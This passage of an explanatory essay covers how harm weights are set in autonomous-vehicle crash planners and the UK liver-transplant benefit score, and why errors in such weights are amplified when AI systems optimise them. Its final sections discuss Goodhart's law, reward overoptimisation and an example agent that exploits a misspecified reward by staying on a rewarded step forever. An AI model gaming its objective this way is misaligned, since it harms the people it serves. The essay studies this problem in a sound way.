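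Suppose one path could lead to a crash with a 20% chance of serious injury or death, including a 2% chance of death, and another could lead to a crash with a 15% chance of serious injury or death, including an 8% chance of death. The second path scores better on MAIS3+. But if all the non-fatal injuries are grade 3, the US fractions give 0.18 × 0.105 + 0.02 = 0.039 for the first path and 0.07 × 0.105 + 0.08 = 0.087 for the second, making the second more than twice as bad.

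Designers can use more than one curve. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) uses separate curves for injuries at or above each grade from 1 to 5, plus one for deaths. A planner could subtract neighbouring curves to find the chance of each grade, then multiply each chance by a weight. The designers would then have to choose the weights openly.

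A measure that separates deaths from injuries can still weight them oddly. *EPSM* (2025), a measure for judging how safely a car perceives its surroundings, gives a probable death a severity of 0.8 to 1, a probable injury of grade 3 or higher (MAIS3+) 0.2 to 0.8, and a probable injury of grade 2 or higher up to 0.2. A grade 3 injury that is certain to happen therefore scores close to 0.8, and a death that is certain to happen scores 1. This makes about 1.25 serious injuries equal to one death, compared with 9.5 under the US fractions.

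### What the rules on personal features require

Geisslinger and colleagues leave age, gender and quality of life out of the harm function, citing the recommendations of ethics committees and the law in many countries. When a crash is unavoidable, the 2017 ruling by Germany's ethics commission prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)".

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made a similar rule binding. If a car can't avoid endangering one person's life or another's, its software may not weigh the two lives by personal characteristics. The law also makes protecting human life the highest priority when a car has to choose between different kinds of harm. A harm function that counts a death and a broken leg equally seems hard to reconcile with that priority.

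The EU expert group, which reported in 2020, treated dilemmas as extreme cases of the risk management that a car does all the time, and recommended shared ethical principles for distributing risk. It also wanted cars to reduce the inequality between vulnerable road users and everyone else. To address this, the Munich planner uses a separate injury curve for pedestrians and cyclists, but it gives every pedestrian the same curve.

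### Average bodies and frail ones

Using a single risk curve for all pedestrians understates the danger to frail people. In a 2013 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Brian Tefft found that a 70-year-old hit by a car at 25 mph had about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. The Munich planner would give both people the same harm score at the same speed.

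Accounting for body size in the speed-change formula doesn't correct for this. Replacing the 75 kg pedestrian with a 15 kg child raises the speed change from 47.6 to 49.5 km/h, but a child's body differs from an adult's in more than mass.

Injury risk also differs by sex. Dipan Bose and colleagues reported in 2011 that female drivers wearing seat belts had 47% higher odds of severe injury than belted male drivers in comparable crashes. A 2021 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, found that part of the gap came from women driving smaller, lighter cars. When the researchers compared similar crashes, the gap for serious injuries was much smaller, but women were still about twice as likely to have a moderate injury, which MAIS3+ leaves out.

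Crash-test dummies have contributed to the problem. For decades, the standard adult dummy represented an average man, and the usual female dummy was the same design scaled down to represent a very small woman. Dummies mainly affect how well seat belts and airbags protect different people. The Munich harm curve comes from real crashes, which include women, but it averages over everyone in the records.

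Moura's *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, calls for dummies that accurately represent disabled people. It also describes a more basic failure in a vision model, which a researcher tested with images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The model didn't recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should drive on. If the software doesn't detect someone, the harm function assigns her no risk and so can't protect her.

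### The case for leaving personal features out

Estimating frailty accurately would lower the risk for some people and raise it for others. Suppose the average curve gives two pedestrians a harm score of 0.3 each. If an age-based curve gave the older one 0.4 and the younger one 0.2, a planner that minimised total risk would steer closer to the younger person. Evans and colleagues describe a similar case from Noah Goodall, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet is less likely to die, so a harm-minimising car would hit that rider, giving people a reason not to wear helmets.

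Moura warns that using health information or survival estimates could disproportionately harm disabled people. If a car predicted that one person would probably die in any crash, it might instead protect someone it was more likely to save. Moura also wrote in 2022 that cars couldn't perceive people well enough to make such distinctions. Even with better sensors, a car would have to guess many people's age or health from their appearance.

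Using age to predict an injury is different from using age to value a life. Predicting injuries by age would give an older pedestrian more protection, whereas counting life-years would give them less. The German commission's wording rules out both when a crash is unavoidable. This is cautious, since a company could otherwise present a judgment about whose life matters more as a technical adjustment for frailty.

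Designers could protect frail people without classifying anyone by fitting the pedestrian curve to the injuries of older people and using it for every pedestrian. The car would then slow down or leave more room around all of them. This would make trips somewhat slower and shift more risk to the car's occupants, but it seems better than using an average that underestimates the danger to many of the people most likely to die. The German rule also allows a car to drive more slowly near a care home or a school, because no unavoidable crash is involved.

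### A planner that minimises total injury

Other designers compare harms directly. In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, James Pickering and Keith Burnham simulate a car that must hit either a rigid barrier or a group of pedestrians. The car estimates the harm from each crash, multiplies it by the number of people at risk and takes the option with the lower total. The calculation gives everyone equal weight and leaves out the pedestrians' ages, although Pickering and Burnham list age as one of the three main influences on pedestrians' injuries.

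They judge a pedestrian's injuries by the speed of impact and an occupant's by how far the front of the car crumples. Each scale has five levels, which carry the squared-factorial weights (36 for level 3 and 576 for level 4), and a result between two levels gets a mixture of their weights. A car that starts at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and brakes hits a pedestrian at 17.3 m/s. This is 62.55% of level 3 and 37.45% of level 4, so the cost per pedestrian is:

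0.6255 × 36 + 0.3745 × 576 = 238

In the simulation, a car with two occupants steers into a single pedestrian at all three starting speeds. When there are two pedestrians, it hits the barrier instead, because Pickering and Burnham score the harm to the occupants at 390 and the harm to the pedestrians at 476.

The total of 390 for the two occupants appears to be a mistake. The crumpling is 29.46% level 3 and 70.54% level 4, which gives 0.2946 × 36 + 0.7054 × 576 = 417 per occupant, or 834 for two. Swapping the two percentages gives the total of 390. With the correct figure, the car would steer into two or even three pedestrians to save its two occupants from the barrier.

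This happens because of how the occupant and pedestrian scales compare. At about 56 km/h, the speed of the standard US frontal crash test, the simulated car crumples by 0.56 m, which the harm function scores at about 33 per occupant. It scores hitting a pedestrian at the same speed at 36. The planner therefore treats a belted occupant in a crash that cars are designed to withstand as almost as badly hurt as an unprotected pedestrian. In the real crashes that Pickering and Burnham cite, every pedestrian hit at 50 to 60 km/h had severe or fatal injuries.

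Adding up harms doesn't require this result, because a more realistic match between the scales could lower the harm assigned to the barrier. But the design would also have trouble complying with another of the German commission's rules, that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't involved.

### Ranking people openly

Evans and colleagues go further and allow designers to rank road users. In their Ethical Valence Theory, everyone near the car has a claim not to be harmed, which is stronger if the likely injury is worse. Each person also has a "valence", a rank that is meant to reflect how acceptable the public would find it to protect them. One example ranks people in this order:

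1. young pedestrians
2. old pedestrians
3. young passengers
4. old passengers
5. other adult pedestrians
6. other adult passengers

A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances its passengers' safety against everyone else's. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the highest-ranked person unless this puts its passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless this puts a higher-ranked person at severe risk. Most of the limits for severe risk are set at the speed change that gives about a 10% chance of a MAIS3+ injury, such as 28 km/h in a frontal collision.

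Evans and colleagues describe a case in which a car carrying a child and two adults must hit a child on foot, another car or a wall. At 54 km/h, every option carries a severe risk. A car with the "altruistic" profile prioritises its passengers and hits the child on foot, while one with the "egoistic" profile hits the wall. At 27 km/h, the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the child. A buyer who chose a profile by its name could easily get the opposite of what they wanted.

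The theory makes the ranking visible, so people can object to it. Evans and colleagues call their work a "what if" study and don't recommend this ranking. They accept that the German rule would seem to allow only categories such as pedestrian and cyclist. Even then, designers would have to decide how severe an injury must be before it changes the car's choice.

### Planners from 2025 and 2026

Some newer systems reuse the Munich harm function. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the Munich formulas for speed change and harm to train a driving program by trial and error in simulated traffic. It keeps the total-risk, equality and worst-off terms, and treats all road users equally in the risk calculation.

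The program's ordinary driving rewards contain a second set of weights. It gains 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting a vehicle and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A crash ends the trip, so the program also misses the 25 points. Ignoring the smaller rewards along the way, hitting a pedestrian is 40 points worse than arriving, and hitting a vehicle is 35 points worse. A pedestrian collision is therefore about 14% worse than a vehicle collision, at any speed. The separate risk calculation may correct for this, but anyone who wants to know how the program values a pedestrian has to examine both the rewards and the risk calculation.

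*Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a car's decisions by a test from negligence law. A precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. In the paper's example, a death costs $1,869,000 and a serious injury $162,000, so about 11.5 serious injuries equal one death. That ratio is close to the US government's for grade 3 injuries, although the paper's dollar values are much lower than the government's because they cover only economic costs.

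The test still depends on what counts as a burden. In one case, a child runs onto a busy highway, and if the car brakes hard, another vehicle could hit it from behind. Kraus and colleagues put the burden of braking at $1,878,000, slightly more than the price of a death, and the expected loss from not braking at $868,190. They conclude that not braking was acceptable. But they multiply the cost of the child's death by its probability, and seem to count a possible passenger death almost in full. If braking had a 40% chance of killing a passenger, that death would add only about $750,000 to the burden, and the conclusion would probably change.

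*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a system that learns from people's preferences in 200 collision scenarios instead of using a fixed formula. One version is designed to minimise casualties, and another to avoid using people merely as a means. The choice of scenarios and of the people who judge them affects how the system weighs harms.

### What companies reveal about cars on the road

Companies that run driverless cars don't publish everything that their planners minimise, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them uses a function like the Munich one. Waymo has used injury-risk models for testing, but that doesn't mean its cars use them to choose a path. In 2021, its researchers simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, and estimated how much the software would have reduced the risk of serious injury in the crashes it couldn't avoid.

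Some companies now train neural networks to drive largely from examples. These networks may have no separate formula for harm, but they still affect who bears risk, for instance by how much room they leave around a cyclist. Researchers would have to use the car's behaviour to infer how much weight each person's risk receives, which is difficult because serious crashes are rare.

*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) analyses reports of crashes involving automated driving systems. Among the types of road user or object that the vehicle could hit, pedestrians, cyclists and other exposed people had the strongest association with minor injury. A planner that counted only MAIS3+ injuries would give no weight to these minor injuries, even if its designers had set out to protect the people who suffer them.

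## What happened when an algorithm allocated livers by predicted life-years?

The UK's rule for allocating donor livers has been public enough for outsiders to test, whereas carmakers keep their planners' objectives mostly private. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and that each centre chose among its own patients by need. Now a computer ranks most adults on the national waiting list each time a suitable liver becomes available.

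The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three possible aims for the scheme. Treating the sickest patients first (need) prevents the most deaths on the waiting list, but some of those patients won't live long after their transplant. Treating the people who would live longest after a transplant (utility) gets the most years from each liver, but more of the sickest patients die. The third aim, benefit, gives priority to the people whose lives a transplant would extend the most.

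A working group set up in 2013 had to find the allocation system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later, the group recommended allocating livers by predicted benefit, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). In simulations described in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, this approach reduced deaths on the list and produced the most life-years.

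### Two predictions and a subtraction

A 2021 methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, defines the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) as the difference between two predictions:

TBS = M2 − M1

M1 is the number of days the patient can expect to live over the next five years without a transplant. M2 is the number they can expect over the same period with this liver. The score is M2 minus M1, so a patient with an M1 of 400 and an M2 of 1,600 scores 1,200. The computer removes patients whose blood group or weight doesn't suit the donor liver, sorts the rest by score and offers the liver to the top patient. If that patient's doctors decline, the next patient gets the offer.

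According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Because it includes facts about the donor, the order of patients can change from one liver to the next.

M1 is the harder of the two to estimate. Statisticians built the original version from the records of 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012. Many of the sickest soon had transplants, so nobody knows how long they would have lived without one. Leaving them out would have made waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list.

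Both predictions stop at five years, or about 1,826 days, so someone who would live another 40 years after a transplant can't have a higher M2 than someone who would live exactly five years.

### Why five years?

The designers explained that they chose five years because five-year data "were readily available", while longer follow-up was not (quoted by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*). Even over five years, the evidence for M1 was limited. Most patients have a transplant, die or leave the list within two years of joining it, so few records cover people who wait longer.

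In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group told officials that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It pointed out that a young person who dies loses more expected years than an old person, and that a long wait can deprive a young adult of a career or a family. Children and very small adults had their own priority for small livers, but other young adults would have to compete with everyone else.

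Five-year survival is a poor proxy for the life-years that the scheme was meant to increase, because about 85% of recipients are still alive after five years. Capping the count at five years leaves out most of the life-years a young patient gains from a successful transplant. Narayanan and colleagues note that the designers' 2024 paper discusses the cap as a limitation but doesn't mention that it lowers young people's priority.

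### Equally ill, half the score

In 2024 Attia, Webb and colleagues published a modelling study of the score in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. They calculated scores for patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit assessed between December 2002 and November 2023, using each patient's age and blood tests combined with representative synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK list.

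The older and younger patients were equally ill by standard measures, but their survival predictions were very different. The median score on UKELD, the British measure of liver disease severity, was 56 in both groups. Both groups also had a median of 16 on MELD, which much of Europe uses, and 18 on the newer American version.

| Median | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant (M1) | 263 days | 861 days |
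| Predicted survival with a transplant (M2) | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| M2 minus M1 | 1,336 days | 712 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 days | 706 days |

The last two rows differ slightly because the median of many differences isn't the same as the difference between two medians. Either way, the older group's benefit is almost twice as large.

Nearly all of that advantage comes from M1, predicted survival without a transplant, which accounts for 598 of the 624 days between 712 and 1,336. M2, predicted survival with a transplant, accounts for the other 26. The cap keeps everyone's M2 in a narrow range near the maximum, so M2 hardly affects the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues observe that the scheme mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant, although its main selling point was that it considered survival after one.

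Even if a transplant guaranteed that a typical younger patient would live the full five years, their score would be only 1,826 − 861 = 965, compared with 1,336 for the typical older patient. To reach 1,336, a younger patient with an M2 of 1,573 days would need an M1 of 237 days, so they would have to be closer to death than the typical older patient.

Attia and colleagues found that some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent. The American and Eurotransplant schemes didn't favour either age group.

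These are modelled scores for one unit's patients, with some synthetic data, so they don't show who received livers. The predictions may also be wrong, because doctors have always removed the sickest patients from the list by giving them transplants. But if older people do die three times sooner than younger people with the same blood tests, M1 reflects a need that the severity scores leave out, and giving those people priority saves lives. Better records could show whether older people do die sooner, but not whether the sixth year after a transplant should count.

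### Counting past the fifth year

Without a transplant, the younger patient is predicted to survive 598 days longer than the older one. The younger patient therefore ranks higher only if their predicted survival after a transplant is longer by more than 598 days. That can't happen when survival is counted over five years (1,826 days), because both groups average about 1,600 days after a transplant. It can easily happen when survival is counted over a lifetime.

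The table extends the median predictions with lifespans invented for illustration. It assumes that 85% of each group are alive five years after a transplant and that nobody lives longer than five years without one. On average, the older survivors live for four of the next five years, eight of the next 15, and ten in all. The younger survivors live for 4.8 of the next five, 13.5 of the next 15, and 30 in all.

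| Years counted after the transplant | Gain, aged 60 or over | Gain, aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the actual cap) | 3.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 7.1 years | 6.0 years |
| 20 | 10.5 years | 13.4 years |
| Lifetime | 12.2 years | 27.4 years |

On these assumptions, the older group stays ahead if the cap is doubled to ten years, but the younger group leads by more than two to one if all remaining years of life are counted. Whoever sets the cap is therefore choosing between age groups, and would have to defend that choice against the arguments about age and fair innings.

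A lifetime horizon also has problems. Statisticians who struggle to predict survival on the list beyond two years would have to forecast it decades ahead. The subtraction also compares a transplant now with no transplant ever, although a patient who can safely wait may get a later liver. Suppose a younger patient who misses this liver will get another in a year unless they die first, which has an 8% chance of happening. By missing this one, they lose on average about 8% of 27.4 years, or 2.2 years. An older patient who will die within nine months without a transplant may not get another liver, and so may lose all 12.2 years. This is a good reason to favour people who can't wait, but it doesn't apply when the ranking passes over a younger patient every time.

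### When cancer seemed to prolong life

The score's first public failure affected patients with liver cancer. The designers had built separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, from different records. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and colleagues showed that the formula predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival means a higher M1 and a lower score, and for most of the scheme's first three years cancer patients rarely got livers through it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that nobody noticed sooner because each model looked sensible by itself; the fault appeared only when researchers ran the same patient through both.

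By then NHS Blood and Transplant had revised the score. Its 2021 results paper behind the revision, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, reports that cancer patients made up 21% of the waiting list but received 12% of the transplants in the year it studied. Statisticians simulated 14 versions of the score on that year's 1,194 patients. The table shows four of them.

| Version | Deaths, or removals because patients got worse | Livers with a cancer patient ranked first | Modelled life-years |
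|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Most life-years | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| Most livers for cancer patients | 52 | 24% | 3,659 |
| Version recommended | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

The group considered only versions that ranked a cancer patient first for at least 10% of livers, but for no more than cancer patients' share of the list. It then recommended one with 200 fewer modelled life-years than the original, a loss of about 5%. The life-year totals come from the models, so the true loss could be larger or smaller. But the group clearly put a fair share for cancer patients ahead of the scheme's stated objective. That seems reasonable when the objective rests on a model with a known fault.

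It set no similar limit for age. People aged 17 to 39 made up 17% of the patients in the simulation. They received 16% of the actual transplants that year, but would have received 14% under the recommended version. People aged 60 or over made up 33% of the patients, and their share of transplants would have risen from 38% to 45%. The paper attributes this shift to giving more livers to cancer patients, who tend to be older.

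The observed survival curves for people on the list were unreliable after two years, so the group also replaced them with curves derived from published studies. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022. In 2025 patient charities were still asking whether the change had worked for cancer patients.

### Fewer deaths on the list

The main argument for the scheme is that fewer people died waiting. Allen and colleagues report that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the first two years, while survival after a transplant got no worse. People also lived longer, on average, from the day they joined the list. The designers had set out to achieve these results, and a score that looked fairer but let more people die would be hard to defend.

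Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since the scheme began, the figure has varied between 6% and 12%, depending on the year they joined. Within two years of joining, it was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. Survival a year after the transplant hasn't changed significantly.

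The scheme's best years were clearly better than the years before it, but its worst were no better. Covid disrupted some of the years under the scheme. Nobody can say how much of the early improvement came from the scoring formula, because the scheme replaced regional lists with a national one at the same time. A national list could have saved lives by itself, since the sickest patients can now receive livers from anywhere in the country.

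### Other ways to get a liver

The score allocates fewer livers than its critics sometimes imply. Patients with sudden liver failure, children and people who need several organs have separate priority. One in ten of the livers that reach the ordinary adult list, chosen at random, goes to patients with rarer conditions, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. These livers were used in about a quarter of transplants in the first seven and a half years. They carry roughly twice the risk of failure, so they aren't an equal substitute for other livers.

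In 2023 the Financial Times quoted Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, as saying that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because they came top of the ranking, and another 285 had received one by other routes.

These figures disprove the claim that young adults can't get a liver through the score. They are consistent with a milder bias against them, since two-thirds of the young recipients got their livers another way.

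Defenders also doubt that the alternatives are better. A reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay summarises two replies in *The Lancet*. In one, Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, so a low score may be right for some of them. In the other, Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, the score critics preferred, also has problems with cancer patients. MELD strongly predicts who will die waiting, according to *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, but it ignores how long people live after a transplant.

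A different benefit score could avoid the fault in how cancer patients were scored. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a single model for both groups, so that adding cancer to a patient's record can't switch them to a different set of predictions. It also says that doctors must first agree whether to consider benefit at all.

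### Need, quality of life and the 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. Seven patient charities sent a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which asked for the score to give more weight to survival beyond five years, now that longer records exist, and to include quality of life. One patient who had waited more than three years described being too ill to work or do much besides nap on the sofa.

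The score gives no weight to suffering that doesn't shorten life. A hypothetical patient would survive all five years without a transplant, at a quality of life of 0.4, and could expect 4.3 years with one, at 0.8. Their Transplant Benefit Score is negative because the operation shortens their expected survival, but they would gain 4.3 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.4 = 1.44 QALYs. Adding quality of life to the score would help this patient, but, like the QALY, it would also place a lower value on saving people whose disability a transplant can't change.

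The review's draft recommendations went further than lengthening the horizon. They proposed a simpler score based on need, with quality of life among the possible measures, according to *NLOS*, a statement by PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile-duct disease that often appears in their twenties or thirties. The draft also said that the new scheme shouldn't use age as an unadjusted variable. The aim would change from benefit to need, but the order of patients might change less than this suggests, because M2 already has little influence.

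The draft also proposed an appeals process. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whose case the Financial Times reported, had found out by accident that the score existed, and then learned that neither she nor her doctors could challenge it. A national panel could already approve exceptional patients for the waiting list, but this didn't move them up the ranking.

Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* in December that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-authored both of the critical *Lancet* papers. Progress may be slow, since PSC Support complained that NHS Blood and Transplant had still not made previously agreed changes after more than five years.

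The same organisation has since changed how it treats age when allocating hearts, announcing on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the old rules put children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, and that doctors and families had protested that children waited five times as long. Critics could see that rule by reading it, but researchers had to calculate scores for hundreds of patients to find the age effect in the liver score.

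### The target matters more than the inputs

Public explanations of the liver score prominently listed its inputs, and people worried about discrimination often check the inputs first, looking for age, sex or race. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the target, the quantity a model predicts, often matters more for fairness. They use the term "target-construct mismatch" when the target is a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure.

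Removing age from the inputs would probably narrow the gap between the two Edinburgh groups, because they were equally ill by other measures. But if older patients die sooner at the same level of illness, the new score would not reflect this, and more of them would die waiting. The cap would also remain, so the score would still ignore any years gained after the fifth. A 30-year-old who stood to gain 40 years and a 70-year-old who stood to gain ten could then have identical scores, and the decision to ignore later years would be even harder to notice.

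In the United States, the healthcare algorithm that used costs as a proxy for need did similar damage because its target was wrong, even though its developers had left out race. It selected patients for extra help with complex conditions. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues traced its bias to American healthcare spending less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. They calculated that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

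The American developers used costs in place of health because hospitals already recorded them. The British designers were right to measure survival, but they measured it over too short a period because the transplant registry already held five years of survival data.

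## Why does a wrong weight matter more when an AI system optimises it?

A program might have £1 million to divide between two options. Each £100,000 it spends can prevent either one death at 80 (option A), worth 10 healthy years, or three leg impairments at 30 (option B), worth 150 years multiplied by the disability weight.

At a weight of 0.06, B gains 9 healthy years and A gains 10, so a program that maximises healthy years spends the whole £1 million on A, preventing ten deaths and no impairments. At 0.07, B gains 10.5, so the program spends everything on B, preventing 30 impairments and no deaths. Splitting the money would gain fewer healthy years unless A and B tied exactly.

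The whole budget switches from one option to the other because the objective is linear. The tenth £100,000 spent on A gains as much as the first, so the option that is better for the first pound is better for every pound. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes this kind of switch geometrically. If the possible plans form a shape with corners, a linear objective is maximised at a corner, and a slight change in its weights can move the best plan to a different corner.

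In their example, an agent must take an unpleasant step, worth −1, to reach a goal worth 100, and then wait an average of 100 turns before trying again. Repeating this cycle earns about 0.97 a turn. If the designers mistakenly give the step a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal, the agent maximises its reward by staying on the step forever. It then earns 5 a turn under the mistaken rewards but loses 1 a turn under the true ones, the worst possible result. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it rewarded a program for putting patients on a waiting list.

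A complete change in spending doesn't always mean a large loss. If 0.07 is the right weight and the program uses 0.06, it gains 100 healthy years instead of 105. But if it uses the 2013 panel weight for a broken lower leg (0.055) when the patients' weight (0.142) is right, it gains 100 instead of 213. Near the tie, a tiny error can reverse a decision that people's lives or legs depend on, while hardly changing the measure's total.

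### Softening the jump

Returns usually diminish in practice, because a road agency can fix its most dangerous junctions first. Suppose four times the money buys only twice the benefit. If x is A's share of the budget and w is the disability weight, the program maximises

10√x + 150w√(1 − x)

and the best split satisfies x/(1 − x) = (10/150w)². At a weight of 0.06 the right-hand side is 1.23, so A gets 55% of the money. At 0.07 it is 0.91, and A gets 48%.

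A funder can also guarantee each group a minimum share, such as 30%.

| Rule for the budget | A's share at a weight of 0.06 | A's share at a weight of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant returns | 100% | 0% |
| Constant returns, at least 30% each | 70% | 30% |
| Diminishing returns | 55% | 48% |

The minimum share limits the loss from a wrong weight. If the program is right to use 0.07, the guarantee reduces the gain from 105 healthy years to 103.5. If it uses 0.055 when 0.142 is right, the guarantee raises the gain from 100 years to about 134. But the guarantee sacrifices many healthy years when the weight is correct and one option is much better. Somebody also has to decide which groups get a guarantee.

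Neither remedy helps with a single choice that can't be split, such as which path a car takes or who gets a particular liver. But a transplant service can set a minimum share for a group across many livers, as NHS Blood and Transplant did for cancer patients.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

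Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. A proxy equals the true goal plus some error, so the options with the highest scores tend to have errors in their favour. Suppose an agency ranks 1,000 junctions by estimated injuries prevented, and the true benefits and the errors follow bell curves of equal spread. The true benefits of the top junctions will then be, on average, only half as far above the mean as their estimates. These junctions are still good choices, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form is the easiest to deal with, since statisticians can correct the estimates with Bayes' rule.

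Extremal Goodhart happens when a search reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy worked. For example, a planner that minimises MAIS3+ injuries might search hundreds of paths and find an unusual one where such injuries are unlikely but mostly fatal.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the proxy without changing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a hospital that ordered fewer scans would find fewer injuries and report lower severity scores, though its patients would be just as badly hurt.

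In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with different aims exploits the measure. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people started breeding them. A transplant centre that knew which blood tests raised a patient's score could time the tests to catch the worst readings.

The damage from optimisation also depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, optimisation does little damage. If very large errors are common enough, a better score goes with a worse result among the highest-scoring options. A disability weight must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the error for any one person, but the number of people affected is much less limited because one faulty rule can run in every car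 in a fleet.

### When the weight is zero

Leaving a harm out of an objective gives it a weight of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot whose objective includes only some of the features of the world that people care about. More of each feature is better, but they all depend on the same limited resource, such as money, time or road space, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

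If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still score higher by lowering an omitted feature a little and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

That minimum might be tolerable. A second theorem covers the worse case. It assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each extra gain matters less or takes more resources to achieve. If an omitted feature can also fall far enough, full optimisation lowers people's well-being below any given level. In an example about recommending online content, the total value to people rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two of the four features the designers reward.

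Several of these assumptions fit harm measures badly:

- Harms often fall together. Driving more slowly prevents deaths, broken legs and sprained necks at once, so a car that reduces one will often reduce the others.
- The number of injuries has a ceiling, since a city has only so many people. An agency that stops spending on whiplash returns whiplash to its old level, and no further.
- Real planners don't optimise completely. They compare a limited set of paths, and traffic law rules out many of those.
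- The model's robot keeps one objective for ever, while the liver scheme's managers revised theirs after four years.

"Without limit" is therefore too strong for most uses of a harm measure. The first theorem's reasoning applies better. Where reducing one harm increases another, the system has no incentive to limit the harm that doesn't affect its score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that it would help if the robot left the omitted features as they are, or if people kept updating the objective. If designers reward the features that currently matter most and the robot wastes nothing, small steps improve things overall. The designers then have to choose which features to reward again before the robot moves too far. Updating the objective works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react.

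### An injury cut-off as the objective

A system rewarded only for avoiding MAIS3+ injuries gets no reward for preventing lesser ones, including those that impair people for life. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car often has to choose between braking gently and braking hard. Gentle braking carries a 0.1% chance of a grade 3 leg injury to someone ahead. Hard braking cuts that to 0.09% but adds a 2% chance that the car behind causes a grade 1 neck injury. The Swedish tables put the risk of lasting impairment at 60% for the leg injury and 16.7% for the neck injury.

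| Over a million such choices | Gentle braking | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| MAIS3+ injuries | 1,000 | 900 |
| Grade 1 neck injuries | 0 | 20,000 |
| Lasting impairments of 1% or more | 600 | 3,880 |

The system brakes hard every time. It prevents 100 serious injuries and causes about 3,300 extra impairments, which aren't counted in its objective. Some people would accept that trade, since many of the impairments would be slight, but the designers never considered it.

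This is an inference from the model and the impairment tables, not an observed result. Waymo's smaller reduction in rear-end injury crashes than in intersection crashes may not support it, because other drivers can hit even a careful car from behind.

### Experiments with wrong rewards

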